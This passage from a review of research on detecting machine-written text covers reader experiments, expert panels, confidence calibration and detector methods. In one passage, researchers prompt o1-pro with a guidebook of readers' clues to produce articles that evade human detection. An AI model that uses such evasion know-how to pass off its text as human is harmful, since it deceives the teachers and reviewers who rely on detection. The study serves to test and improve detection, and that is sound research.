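Kalashnikova and colleagues found that readers were better at judging structured and factual formats than more complex genres. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), which used models of the GPT-2 era, machine-written recipes were easier to spot than stories or news. Readers cited common-sense errors in 26% of their explanations for recipes, compared with 10% for stories and for news. The advantage for recipes has probably shrunk as models have stopped making such errors. Poetry seems to be harder. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers identified poems correctly 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

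Detectors generally do better on longer texts, which contain more evidence, but readers may not. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 42 judges correctly classified 76% of questionnaire answers, an unusually high score, but they did better on the shorter ones. As answers got longer, the judges became less likely to recognise human ones, perhaps because they assumed that nobody would write that much in a questionnaire. The surgeons who scored 54% after reading whole manuscripts are another sign that length alone doesn't help.

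### Whether practice helps

Early attempts to train readers achieved little. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), untrained people rated short passages on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". They were right 58% of the time with GPT-2, but only 50% with the newer GPT-3. The researchers tried three kinds of brief training. Only one, which showed people examples and explained the relevant signs, had a significant effect, raising accuracy to about 55%. In one of the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, participants learned immediately whether each answer was right, but scored only 51.2%.

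Readers did better in the Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts of many kinds and asked it to continue in the same style. Each of 254 native speakers then saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one from the real text and one from the model's continuation, and had to pick the human one. The control group saw their results only at the end and scored 55.4%. Those who saw the right answer after every pair scored 65.1% overall and improved as they went.

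Participants initially expected machine text to be formal, carefully prepared and harder to read. But they found the machine passage easier to read about 70% of the time, so many mistook it for the human one. Feedback weakened these assumptions. Participants who received it were more accurate when the machine passage was less specific than the human one, the only difference in style that significantly affected their accuracy.

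The task was easier than a teacher's because participants knew that exactly one passage in each pair came from a machine. They were also learning about a single model, and what they learned could be useless or misleading with the next one. How often they said they used language models made no difference here, although people who write with them daily have done much better in other experiments.

Practice without feedback seems to help little. Kalashnikova and colleagues measured a learning effect of 0.1 to 0.2%, which they call negligible. On JudgeGPT, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items but declined after about 30, probably because people got tired. For a teacher with 60 essays to mark, the decline is the greater concern.

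### Who comes under suspicion

The misleading rules affect some writers more than others. Participants in the self-presentation experiments were more likely to suspect someone who made grammatical mistakes or chose unusual words. The Czech readers suspected formal, carefully prepared prose, so a student who writes formally would have been more likely to be wrongly suspected.

Readers' judgments also depend on who they think the writer is. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed Americans press releases with the names and photographs of fictional freelancers. The study paired each group of freelancers with both ordinary writing and writing styled to suggest AI, so the groups differed mainly in who had supposedly written the text.

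| Presented as | Suspected of using AI | Compared with | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.2% | Women | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 42.0% | White American | 35.1% |
| White | 40.2% | Black | 37.2% |

Only the difference between men and women held up in the full analysis, and it appeared mainly when the writing sounded like AI. The gap for East Asian names was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style, and the racial gap was never significant. Kadoma and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought men were more likely to use new technology. They had also expected participants to suspect people who seemed not to be native English speakers, but found only weak support for this.

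Participants rated their likelihood of hiring a freelancer at roughly 70 to 80 out of 100 when they did not suspect AI use, and at about 40 when they strongly suspected it. The drop was similar for all groups and did not depend on whether the freelancer had used AI.

### From experiments to real accusations

The models in these experiments are old, dating from 2024 or earlier where the papers name them. The experiments don't show whether readers would do worse with newer models, which no longer show some familiar tells, or better, since people have now seen much more machine text.

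Most of the machine texts also came straight from a model, whereas a student or an applicant can edit the output. Readers do very badly when they have to judge mixtures. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* reports an experiment in which people sorted texts into five categories, from entirely human to entirely machine-generated. They placed 17% of human texts and 10% of machine texts correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random sorting.

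Balanced samples also hide the effect of the base rate. At the error rates in the table above, lecturers judging 100 theses, half of them machine-written, would make about 28 correct accusations and 18 false ones. If only 10 were machine-written, they would make about 6 correct accusations and 32 false ones. Lecturers who knew that cheating was rare might accuse fewer people, but an experiment with a fixed balance cannot show how many fewer.

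The passages were also mostly short, often about 100 words, and written by strangers. A teacher usually has a whole essay and may remember what the student wrote last term. That knowledge might help, but the teacher also has opinions about the student, and Kadoma and colleagues found that even a name and a photograph can affect whom people suspect.

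## Experiments with readers who use language models often

Most participants in the experiments described so far could barely tell machine text from human text, but some readers do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five freelancers who often used language models for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on one.

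### Five readers and 300 articles

The human articles were non-fiction pieces from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and *National Geographic*, and averaged roughly 650 to 800 words. A model wrote a counterpart to each one from its title, subtitle and approximate length. The articles came in five batches of 60, half of them machine-written. Readers saw one article at a time, in random order and without its title. They judged whether a human or a machine had written it, rated their confidence and explained their reasons in a paragraph. They read about 8 to 12 articles an hour.

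The researchers began by asking five people of varied backgrounds to judge a mix of human articles and articles by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. The four who did not use language models for writing called 56.7% of the machine articles machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The fifth, who edited machine text every day, was almost always right.

To find more readers like this one, the researchers recruited ten frequent users of language models who had worked as editors or writers. Each took a test of five articles, each of which at most two of the original five people had judged correctly. Five recruits got at least four right, and four of those then judged at least 90% of the whole batch correctly. These four and the original reader formed the panel.

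The panel's results on the GPT-4o batch are therefore partly due to selection, since no one who had done badly on it joined the panel. The other four batches contained new articles, so they are a fairer test. The table shows the share of machine-written articles that the majority caught and the results of the five readers judging alone. The majority did not call any human article machine-written.

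| Machine articles by | Caught by majority | Caught by average reader | Caught by weakest reader | Human articles flagged by average reader | Highest share flagged by one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 92.7% | 86.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 94.7% | 86.7% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 79.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
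| o1-pro, humanised | 100% | 74.0% | 0% | 7.3% | 23.3% |

The Claude batch tested whether the readers had learned only ChatGPT's habits. Four readers had never used Claude, and three still caught at least 96.7% of its articles. The fourth, who relied heavily on particular words and did not know which ones Claude overuses, caught 80% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human ones.

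For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o wrote articles using the names of real people and places from the human originals, then rewrote them sentence by sentence. The paraphrasing made almost no difference to the results. Readers mentioned typical machine vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations, compared with 69.8% for the GPT-4o articles without paraphrasing. GPT-4o did the paraphrasing itself, so it may have replaced some of its typical words with other typical ones.

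OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, while the experiments were under way. None of the readers had used a model of this kind. The majority failed to recognize one article, about the search for a hidden planet in the solar system, as the work of o1-pro, the stronger version of o1. The three readers who concentrated most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few of their usual clues in it.

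The last batch tested whether a model could evade the panel if it knew what the readers looked for. The researchers paid each reader $45 for a list of the clues they used and combined the lists into a guidebook. They then gave o1-pro the guidebook, with human and machine articles as examples, and told it to write articles that a reader with the same guidebook would not catch. The panel's majority vote was correct on all 60 articles. The detector GPTZero caught 46.7% of the humanised machine articles.

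### Behind the majority vote

One reader correctly identified 5 of o1-pro's 30 articles as machine-written, and none of the humanised ones. This reader had started to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro uses them often. Nobody told the readers which of their answers were wrong, so this one had no way to notice the mistake.

Since this reader called every humanised article human, the majority could be right about an article only if at least three of the other four readers were. Those four made nine mistakes on the 30 articles. Each must have been on a different article, because two on the same one would have made the majority wrong. The vote on those nine articles was therefore three to two, and one more mistake on any of them would have ended the majority's perfect score.

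Across all five batches, the average reader caught 86.9% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. These readers were therefore about 15 times as likely to flag a machine article as a human one, a likelihood ratio of about 15, compared with about 1.4 for the ordinary readers tested by Kalashnikova and colleagues. In a class where a machine wrote 10 of the 100 essays, such a reader would correctly flag about nine essays but still wrongly flag about five.

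The majority would do much better. It made no errors on 150 human articles, though its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%, which would mean about two false accusations in the same class. The human articles had also all been professionally edited. Student essays might be easier to recognise as human because they contain more mistakes, or harder because schools teach the tidy structures that readers associate with machines. At the study's rates, five readers would cost about $14 per article, so few schools could afford a panel for more than the occasional disputed essay.

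### Which clues worked

Russell and colleagues worked out categories for the readers' explanations by hand, then had GPT-4o sort the explanations into them. Many explanations fell into several categories. The table shows eight of them.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What readers associated with machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Words such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant" |
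| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only... but also", lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No mistakes, no dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe content without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Experts who all talk alike, and like the article |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, irrelevant detail |
| Conclusions | 13.1% | A cheerful summary at the end |
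| Names and titles | 11.7% | Experts called Emily Carter or Sarah Thompson |

In late 2024 the readers took dashes as a sign of a human writer, but the em dash has since become the best-known punctuation tell for machine text.

The readers looked for different clues. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but only one reader noticed. Another paid most attention to whether quotations sounded natural, and a third to how specific the details were and how well the article flowed. These differences probably help explain why the readers' majority vote did so much better than individual readers, because people who rely on different clues tend to make different mistakes.

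With o1-pro, the readers more often looked for signs of human writing. For instance, journalists repeat "says", while models vary it with "notes" or "explains". The humanising instructions removed some of the models' usual words, and mentions of vocabulary in correct explanations fell from 57.1% to 42.3%. But the instructions also left new traces, as the humanised articles often quoted real people and used titles such as "Dr." for them far more than journalists do.

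The same clues could also mislead readers. Of the explanations for wrongly flagged human articles, 31% mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". The four people who did not write with language models made broader mistakes. They suspected any unusual or fancy word and any neutral tone, and they thought that people write more grammatically than machines. Jakesch and colleagues had found similar errors with much older models. The experienced readers seem to have known which words models overuse, while the others had only a general idea of how a machine should sound.

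### Specialists in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) also reported high accuracy, including in languages other than English, in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* Their 19 readers were native speakers who worked on language technology and knew machine text well, and ranged from final-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. They judged about 8,800 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages and were right 87.6% of the time on average.

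In 17 of the 21 tests, the reader saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to pick the human one. Only two tests, on Arabic tweets and Russian academic summaries, showed a single text at a time, which is what a teacher usually has to judge. Most tests had just one reader, so a result for a language may reflect the reader as much as the language.

Readers' accuracy was at or near 100% for Russian and Italian news, answers on the Chinese website Zhihu, and English summaries of peer reviews, but 50.1% for Arabic tweets. The Arabic result comes from one reader, who judged 900 tweets in four dialects. Two-thirds of the tweets were machine-written, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 66.7%. The reader recognised 64% of the human tweets and about 43% of the machine ones, so a verdict of "machine" had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

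Accuracy on Vietnamese Wikipedia was 50.7%, even though the human and machine versions were shown side by side. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o imitates Wikipedia well because it was trained on it. They had also told the model to match the length of the original. In the test on Chinese government reports, the human texts were usually longer, and the reader made mistakes mainly when the lengths were similar.

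Some of the high scores depended heavily on formatting. In a test on articles from an Egyptian newspaper, the human texts were solid blocks, while GPT-4o's were divided into paragraphs, and the reader was right 92.7% of the time. The researchers think the human texts may have lost their formatting during collection, in which case people reading the newspaper would not have this clue. In the Italian test, models often put titles between double asterisks, and two or three examples were enough to make the reader confident. The Japanese result is given as 86.4% in one place and 62% in another, and only the lower figure produces the reported average of 87.6%.

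The readers then wrote new prompts that told the models to avoid these habits, for instance by including specific details and leaving out formatting. When the same readers repeated 13 of the tests, their average accuracy on them fell from roughly 87% to 72.5%. For the Egyptian newspaper it fell from 92.7% to 52%. Some patterns remained, but they took longer to find. The Italian reader needed 10 to 20 articles to notice that the models still left out numbers and specific details, and more than 200 to recognise each model's consistent style.

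The researchers also asked some readers which texts they preferred. Those who could identify the human text generally preferred it, while those who could not tended to prefer the machine-written one, so a reader's preference is a poor guide to who wrote a text.

### Why the results differ from those of ordinary readers

Seeing two texts side by side makes the task easier, and it is possible to estimate by how much. Suppose each text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is, and these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for human texts and one for machine texts. If the centres of the curves are d standard deviations apart, and the reader does not lean towards either answer, then

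accuracy on single texts = Φ(d ÷ 2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An accuracy of 87.6% on pairs gives a d of about 1.63, which corresponds to about 79% on single texts. Pairing would then account for some nine percentage points, and the specialists would still be well ahead of the 59% that ordinary readers scored with Kalashnikova and colleagues.

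Other results suggest that pairing is only part of the explanation. Czech readers in the experiment by Milička and colleagues also saw pairs, but scored only 55.4% without feedback. The panel assembled by Russell and colleagues judged single texts, and on the four batches after selection its members were individually right about 90% of the time. Each batch contained both versions of every article, so a reader might have compared them. But the four people who did not write with language models had the same opportunity and scored no better than chance.

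They also read the same full-length articles and had to explain every verdict, so length and effort are unlikely to be the main reasons for the panel's success. A specialist can still fail on very short texts, as happened with the Arabic tweets. But length cannot explain the Vietnamese results, where readers scored 80.3% on short news summaries and 50.7% on short Wikipedia introductions.

Specialists' accuracy varied by genre from about 50% to 100% in the tests by Wang and colleagues. News, essays and answers to questions were generally easy to judge, while tweets and Wikipedia articles were harder. The panel judged only journalism, so its near-perfect record may not carry over to other kinds of writing. The pilot study included stories from the online forum Reddit, but its published false positive rates contradict its description of the results. Taken literally, the rates mean that the best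 reader flagged 93.3% of the human stories as machine-written. They are probably the share of human stories that readers classified correctly.

Single readers found humanised text harder to identify in both studies. Better prompts lowered the specialists' scores by about 15 percentage points, and the average member of the panel fell from 88% accuracy on plain o1-pro text to 83% on humanised o1-pro text. The studies seem to disagree about prompts because the panel's majority still caught every humanised article. The specialists' scores may have fallen further because their original texts contained formatting clues that a prompt could easily remove.

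Experience with language models is the best-supported explanation for the remaining gap. On the same GPT-4o articles, people who wrote or edited with language models did far better than people who did not, although selection exaggerated the difference. In a 2023 comparison cited by Wang and colleagues, eight frequent users of language models averaged above 90% on text by GPT-3.5, while nine other people scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese.

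How people use language models seems to matter. One of the four people whose accuracy was near chance used them every day, but not for writing. This may be why the Czech experiment found no link between accuracy and how often people said they used language models. Subject knowledge does not make up for a lack of experience using models for writing. Ramos lists an experiment in which professional running coaches often could not tell a model's half-marathon training plan from an expert's.

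However, experience does not guarantee skill. Of the ten experienced editors and writers recruited for the panel, five passed the five-article test and four of those did well on the full batch, so six failed to qualify. Someone guessing would pass the test about 19% of the time, so about two of the ten could be expected to pass by luck. Luck cannot explain four people also doing well on the full batch. The panel's ability was real, but its members were the best of a small group, so someone who writes with ChatGPT every day cannot assume the same accuracy. Other abilities may also matter. In a 2024 experiment with 203 people, cited by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was strongly related to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but not to smartphone or social media use.

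### No repeat on the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with models released in 2026. Wang and colleagues published the final version of their study in July 2026, but the texts came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest model whose text the panel read was o1-pro, from December 2024. Desai and colleagues tested 72 language models as judges of authorship, including the strongest ones available in late 2026, but did not test human readers.

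In a smaller study, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for machine-written answers in an online survey. They suspected 17.9% of the responses and agreed with each other fairly well (0.718, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their verdicts largely matched the results of a separate set of automatic checks. The researchers attribute this success mainly to respondents making little effort to hide their use of AI.

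Vocabulary, the panel's favourite clue, is one of the quickest to change between generations of models. How a text is constructed may change more slowly. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared human short stories with versions by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A classifier that used narrative choices, such as how a plot unfolds, but no measures of style scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed machine stories and false alarms. Machine stories tended to spell out their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while human stories tended to move back and forth in time and leave their characters' choices more morally ambiguous.

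Readers on the panel already noticed related problems, such as too much explanation and a lack of surprises. But these stories averaged about 4,750 words, and the classifier was trained on more than 50,000 of them. No one has tested whether a person could recognise the same patterns in one school essay.

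## How well readers' confidence matches their accuracy

The panel of experienced readers and the people who could only guess all rated how sure they were of each verdict. Outside an experiment, people who receive a verdict often have only how confident the reader sounds to judge it by. That confidence is useful only if confident readers are right more often, and in most experiments with text they are not.

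### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers ask readers how likely each of their answers is to be right, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a teacher judges 100 essays, half of them machine-written, and can state any confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%.

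| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 90% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 35 points |

The average gap between the teacher's confidence and accuracy is (10 × 0 + 20 × 5 + 20 × 10 + 30 × 20 + 20 × 35) ÷ 100 = 16 points, a calibration error of 0.16. The teacher felt 73% sure on average and was right 57% of the time.

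Confidence reports help separate right verdicts from wrong ones only if accuracy rises with confidence, and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee that. A teacher who was right 57% of the time and reported 57% confidence on every essay would have a calibration error of zero, but the reports wouldn't help anyone tell which verdicts to trust. In the table, answers given with 90% confidence were right no more often than those given with 60%. If accuracy did rise with confidence, a school could learn to adjust the teacher's reports downward, even if they were all too high.

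Small groups of answers also produce gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. A perfectly calibrated teacher who gave only five answers at 80% confidence would show an average gap of 13 points, in either direction, on those answers.

Many studies record confidence on a rating scale instead of as a percentage. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), a study of photographs, converts ratings from 1 to 7 into probabilities by treating 1 as a guess, 7 as certainty and the steps between as equal, so a rating of c becomes 0.5 + (c − 1) ÷ 12. The same measurements work for language models, and Desai and colleagues found that Claude models understate their confidence while DeepSeek overstates it.

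### Similar confidence, very different accuracy

When Russell and colleagues gave people articles by GPT-4o, the four who did not write with language models rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, and the experienced readers averaged 4.39. Converted in the same way, these ratings are about 88% and 92%, though the conversion is rough because the scale ran from "least confident" to "most confident" without percentages. The first group was right about 52% of the time and the second about 95%, although selection inflated the second figure. The groups differed by more than 40 percentage points in accuracy but by only about a third of a point in confidence on the five-point scale.

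Among the experienced readers, confidence was more informative. The table sets it beside their accuracy on each batch of 60 articles.

| Machine articles by | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average reader right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.39 | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.38 | 92.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 4.48 | 95.3% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 4.21 | 88.0% | 98.3% |
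| o1-pro, humanised | 15.1% of ratings were 1 | 83.3% | 100% |

Readers were most confident on the batch where they individually did best, and less confident on o1-pro's articles, where they did worse. Nobody had told them about their mistakes, so they apparently noticed that their usual clues were missing. But the majority was still right about almost every article. A school that ignored the panel's verdicts on the humanised articles because several readers were unsure would have thrown out 60 correct verdicts.

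### Teachers who were sure and wrong

Teachers were already overconfident about spotting text from early versions of ChatGPT. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, showed 89 trainee teachers in Germany four English essays, two by school students learning the language and two by ChatGPT. The trainees knew that half were machine text. Their confidence averaged 77% on a scale from 50% ("I guessed") to 100% ("very sure"), but they were right 49% of the time. In a second experiment, 200 more experienced teachers who were native English speakers averaged 80% confidence and 55% accuracy.

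Neither the trainees nor the experienced teachers were more confident when they were right. Both groups were about nine points less confident when they answered "machine" than when they answered "student". The trainees' suspicions were no evidence of machine writing, since they suspected 45.1% of the machine essays and 46.3% of the student ones. The experienced teachers were 1.4 times as likely to suspect a machine essay as a student one, the same ratio as for the ordinary readers tested by Kalashnikova and colleagues. Both experiments used the same two ChatGPT essays, so the accuracy figures depend heavily on those two texts.

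Waltzer, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays Generated*, used more texts, with 50 paragraphs from ChatGPT and 50 that high school students had written by hand under supervision. Teachers picked the machine paragraph in 70% of pairs and students in 62%. Participants rated their confidence before the test and after each pair, and at the end estimated how many pairs they had got right. None of these measures predicted accuracy, and the researchers called confidence "essentially useless" as an indicator. Each person judged only six pairs, which is a noisy measure of ability, but an analysis of more than 1,200 individual answers also found no significant link between confidence and accuracy.

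Experiments from before ChatGPT's release had conflicting results. Zaitsu and colleagues cite one with GPT-2's poems in which confidence and accuracy rose together, while Fleckenstein and colleagues cite one with GPT-2's literary texts in which they were unrelated. A more recent experiment, *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, tested 35 medical and humanities experts, who got 70% of 69 decisions right. It found no significant difference in confidence between groups, but it was too small to rule out a large difference.

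### When the surest answers are the worst

In the Czech experiment, Milička and colleagues plotted readers' accuracy against their confidence, rated from 1 to 7. Among readers who got no feedback on their answers, accuracy fell as confidence rose. In their statistical model, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.87, so the odds were less than half as high at 7 as at 1. At the top rating, these readers were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

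Firm belief in a wrong rule, such as that the human passage is the one that is easier to read, could produce this result. Without feedback, readers' odds of being right were nearly eight times as high when the human passage seemed easier as when it did not. With feedback the ratio was 3.4, so readers relied on the rule much less. Several people without feedback were wrong so consistently that guessing is an unlikely explanation, and nobody who received feedback did this.

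Feedback barely changed average confidence, which was 4.2 with it and 4.3 without. But at confidence ratings of about 5 and above, readers who received feedback were clearly more accurate than those who did not, and the difference was greatest at 7. Within the feedback group, accuracy rose with confidence, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .086). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that feedback removed misplaced confidence than that it made confidence a reliable sign of accuracy.

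Teachers seldom get such feedback. When a student denies using a model, the teacher often never learns whether the denial is true. Teachers also learn nothing from the machine-written essays they fail to detect, so they can go on using a mistaken rule for years.

Better models may also make untrained readers more confident in their mistakes. In the Japanese survey by Zaitsu and colleagues, the comment by OpenAI's o1 passed for human most often, and people were more confident in their judgments of it than of the comment by the older GPT-4o. The survey used only one comment from each model, so the difference may come from those particular texts. The experienced readers on the American panel, by contrast, were less confident about articles by the related o1-pro.

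Some readers also seem to bring a fixed attitude to every text. Loth and colleagues sorted the visitors to their website into "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones. Their method would divide any set of people into groups, and these groups were only moderately distinct. But a person who rates every news item as probably machine-written will sound just as convinced about the items people wrote.

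### Photographs as evidence

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the study of photographs by Tan and colleagues. They collected 200 authentic pictures of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as cracked screens, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators produce counterparts. Each of 136 volunteers judged 20 pictures, half of them authentic. The volunteers were right in 64.8% of their answers, excluding the 5.4% that were "unsure". Their accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence of 2 to 82% at a confidence of 7.

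The average confidence rating of 5.18 converts to about 85%, 20 points above the actual accuracy. The calibration error was also 0.20, which suggests that people were overconfident at nearly every point on the scale. Tan and colleagues describe this confidence as well calibrated, which is generous, since people who were completely certain were wrong 18% of the time. But accuracy rose with confidence, so an insurer could give more weight to a confident answer than to a hesitant one.

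One reason may be that the pictures varied more in difficulty than the Czech passages, which all came from one model. Viewers recognised 93.0% of the pictures from one generator and 83.1% of those from another, but only about half of those from the three hardest. People are rightly confident when a fake is obvious. Response times fit this explanation. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, so the pictures people answered quickly were often easy ones. The Czech readers also answered faster when they were confident, but their faster answers were no more accurate. The published curve for photographs pools all six generators, and confidence might be a much worse guide to accuracy on pictures from the best ones alone.

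A picture can show something impossible, or something nobody would do. One volunteer rejected a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes because nobody would put them on the same plate. Prose offers fewer clues of this kind, because a person could have chosen any of the words a model uses.

Viewers had more trouble with receipts, the pictures most like text. They wrongly rejected 51.3% of the real ones, compared with 35.8% of real pictures overall, pointing to creases, warped paper and uneven lettering, all normal on printed receipts. They also caught 70.9% of the fakes, so a verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all the photographs. Viewers knew which flaws to look for but not how often they occur in genuine receipts, just as readers who suspect a journalist of using a model because of the word "crucial" misjudge how often people write it.

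### Agreement among readers

If one reader's confidence is a poor guide, a school might ask several readers and trust them when they agree. This works when readers are better than chance and make different mistakes. The majority of five independent readers is right 68% of the time if each reader is right 60% of the time, but only 41% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. If all five follow the same rule, they will always agree, and their verdicts will be no more informative than one reader's.

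Likelihood ratios from several readers' verdicts, like those from several tells, can be multiplied only if they are independent. Three independent verdicts of "machine" with a ratio of 1.4 each give a combined ratio of about 2.7. If all three readers were reacting to the same em dashes, the combined ratio is still 1.4.

Readers judge texts by similar rules because they share expectations, for example that a machine will not write badly. Fleckenstein and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one deliberately weak essay, and 178 of the 200 experienced teachers attributed it to a student. The teachers were also most confident when they judged a weak essay to be a student's, so neither their confidence nor a majority vote would have identified this one as machine-written.

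Readers can favour one set of texts as human even when both sets are machine-written. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot, after warning some of them that software would check the result for AI. Both groups submitted text that was almost entirely the chatbot's. Another 251 people then compared pieces from the two groups and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons, although Tabach found no measurable difference in style. This preference is statistically significant in a test that treats every comparison as independent, but there were only 41 pieces, so a few that happened to sound human could account for it.

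AI models also share mistakes. Tan and colleagues gave their pictures to four models from three companies, and 38.8% of the fakes were missed by all four. If the models had made their errors independently, that figure would have been about 9.9%.

Agreement among readers on Russell and colleagues' panel was stronger evidence because they mostly relied on different clues. Before counting how many readers agree, it therefore helps to know why each reached the verdict and whether they had talked to one another first.

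### A witness who is certain

The value of a reader's certainty as evidence depends on how often that reader has been right when certain. For the Czech readers without feedback, complete certainty was slight evidence for the opposite answer. For the viewers of photographs, it was evidence for the answer they gave, with a likelihood ratio of 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or about 4.6, if they were equally accurate on authentic and fake pictures. Where one picture in ten is fake, a viewer's certainty that a picture is fake raises the probability from 10% to about 34%, so the viewer would still be wrong more often than right.

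People may expect confidence to be a better guide to accuracy than it is because they are thinking of eyewitnesses. Waltzer and colleagues cite research on police line-ups in which confidence and accuracy were closely related when the line-up was unbiased and it was the witness's first identification. The relationship weakened sharply in later or biased tests. A teacher who reads an essay after seeing a detector's score or hearing a colleague's suspicion is in a situation more like the biased test. An eyewitness can also compare a face with a memory of the person, but the teacher never saw anyone write the essay.

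A school could test how well a teacher's confidence matches their accuracy by giving them a mix of human essays and essays from current models, all on the same task and of known origin, and recording a verdict and a confidence level for each. But the results can become outdated quickly, as they would have for the panel member who did well on the earlier batches and then missed most of o1-pro's articles.

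## Software detectors and language models as judges

Unlike most readers, the best detectors and the best general-purpose language models now make very few mistakes when a person or a model wrote the whole text. Both are less reliable on human writing that a model has polished, and both can fail on short messages.

### Two ways to build a detector

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A model mostly picks tokens that it considers probable, while people more often choose something a model would not expect. The detector runs the finished text through a language model, notes the probability of each token given the ones before it, and averages the logarithms:

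score = (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. If the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their base-2 logarithms are −1, −1, −2 and −2, and the score is their average, −1.5. A more surprising phrase, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32, scores −3. The higher the score, the more the text looks machine-written. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, call this the simplest detection method.

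People also write predictable text, such as standard legal clauses, and an unusual request can make a model write something surprising. Binoculars, an open-source detector that Russell and colleagues tested, compares the predictions of two language models, which helps correct for how surprising any text on the subject would be.

Pangram and GPTZero instead use neural networks trained on many texts labelled human or machine. Emi and Spero (2024), in a technical report for Pangram, describe pairing human texts with closely matched machine texts, so that the network cannot simply learn which subjects machines write about. They then look for human texts that the network wrongly flags and retrain it on these, with new machine counterparts. Such a classifier can pick up differences that nobody has thought of, but only if its training examples contain them. This is probably why Pangram missed most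 of GPT-5.4's abstracts until the company updated it.

### What a cut-off costs

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago audited four detectors and declared no conflicts of interest. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write passages of similar length on the same topics. They asked how much machine text each detector would miss if a school let it wrongly flag only a small share of human texts. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4, whose passages were the hardest for GPTZero and OriginalityAI to detect.

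| Human passages the detector may flag | Missed by Pangram | Missed by OriginalityAI | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5% | 0.35% | 23.0% | 100% |
| About 1% | 0.15% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| About 5% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

GPTZero jumped from 2.9% to 100% because it gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1, and about 0.7% of the human passages scored as high as the machine ones. Moving the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore made almost no difference. A school that wanted to flag fewer than 0.7% of human passages would have had to set the cut-off so high that GPTZero flagged nothing.

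Jabarian and Imas also compared detectors by genre, which in their collection largely corresponds to length. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the share of human passages that the detector wrongly flagged. The second is the share of machine passages it missed, for whichever of the four models had the highest miss rate.

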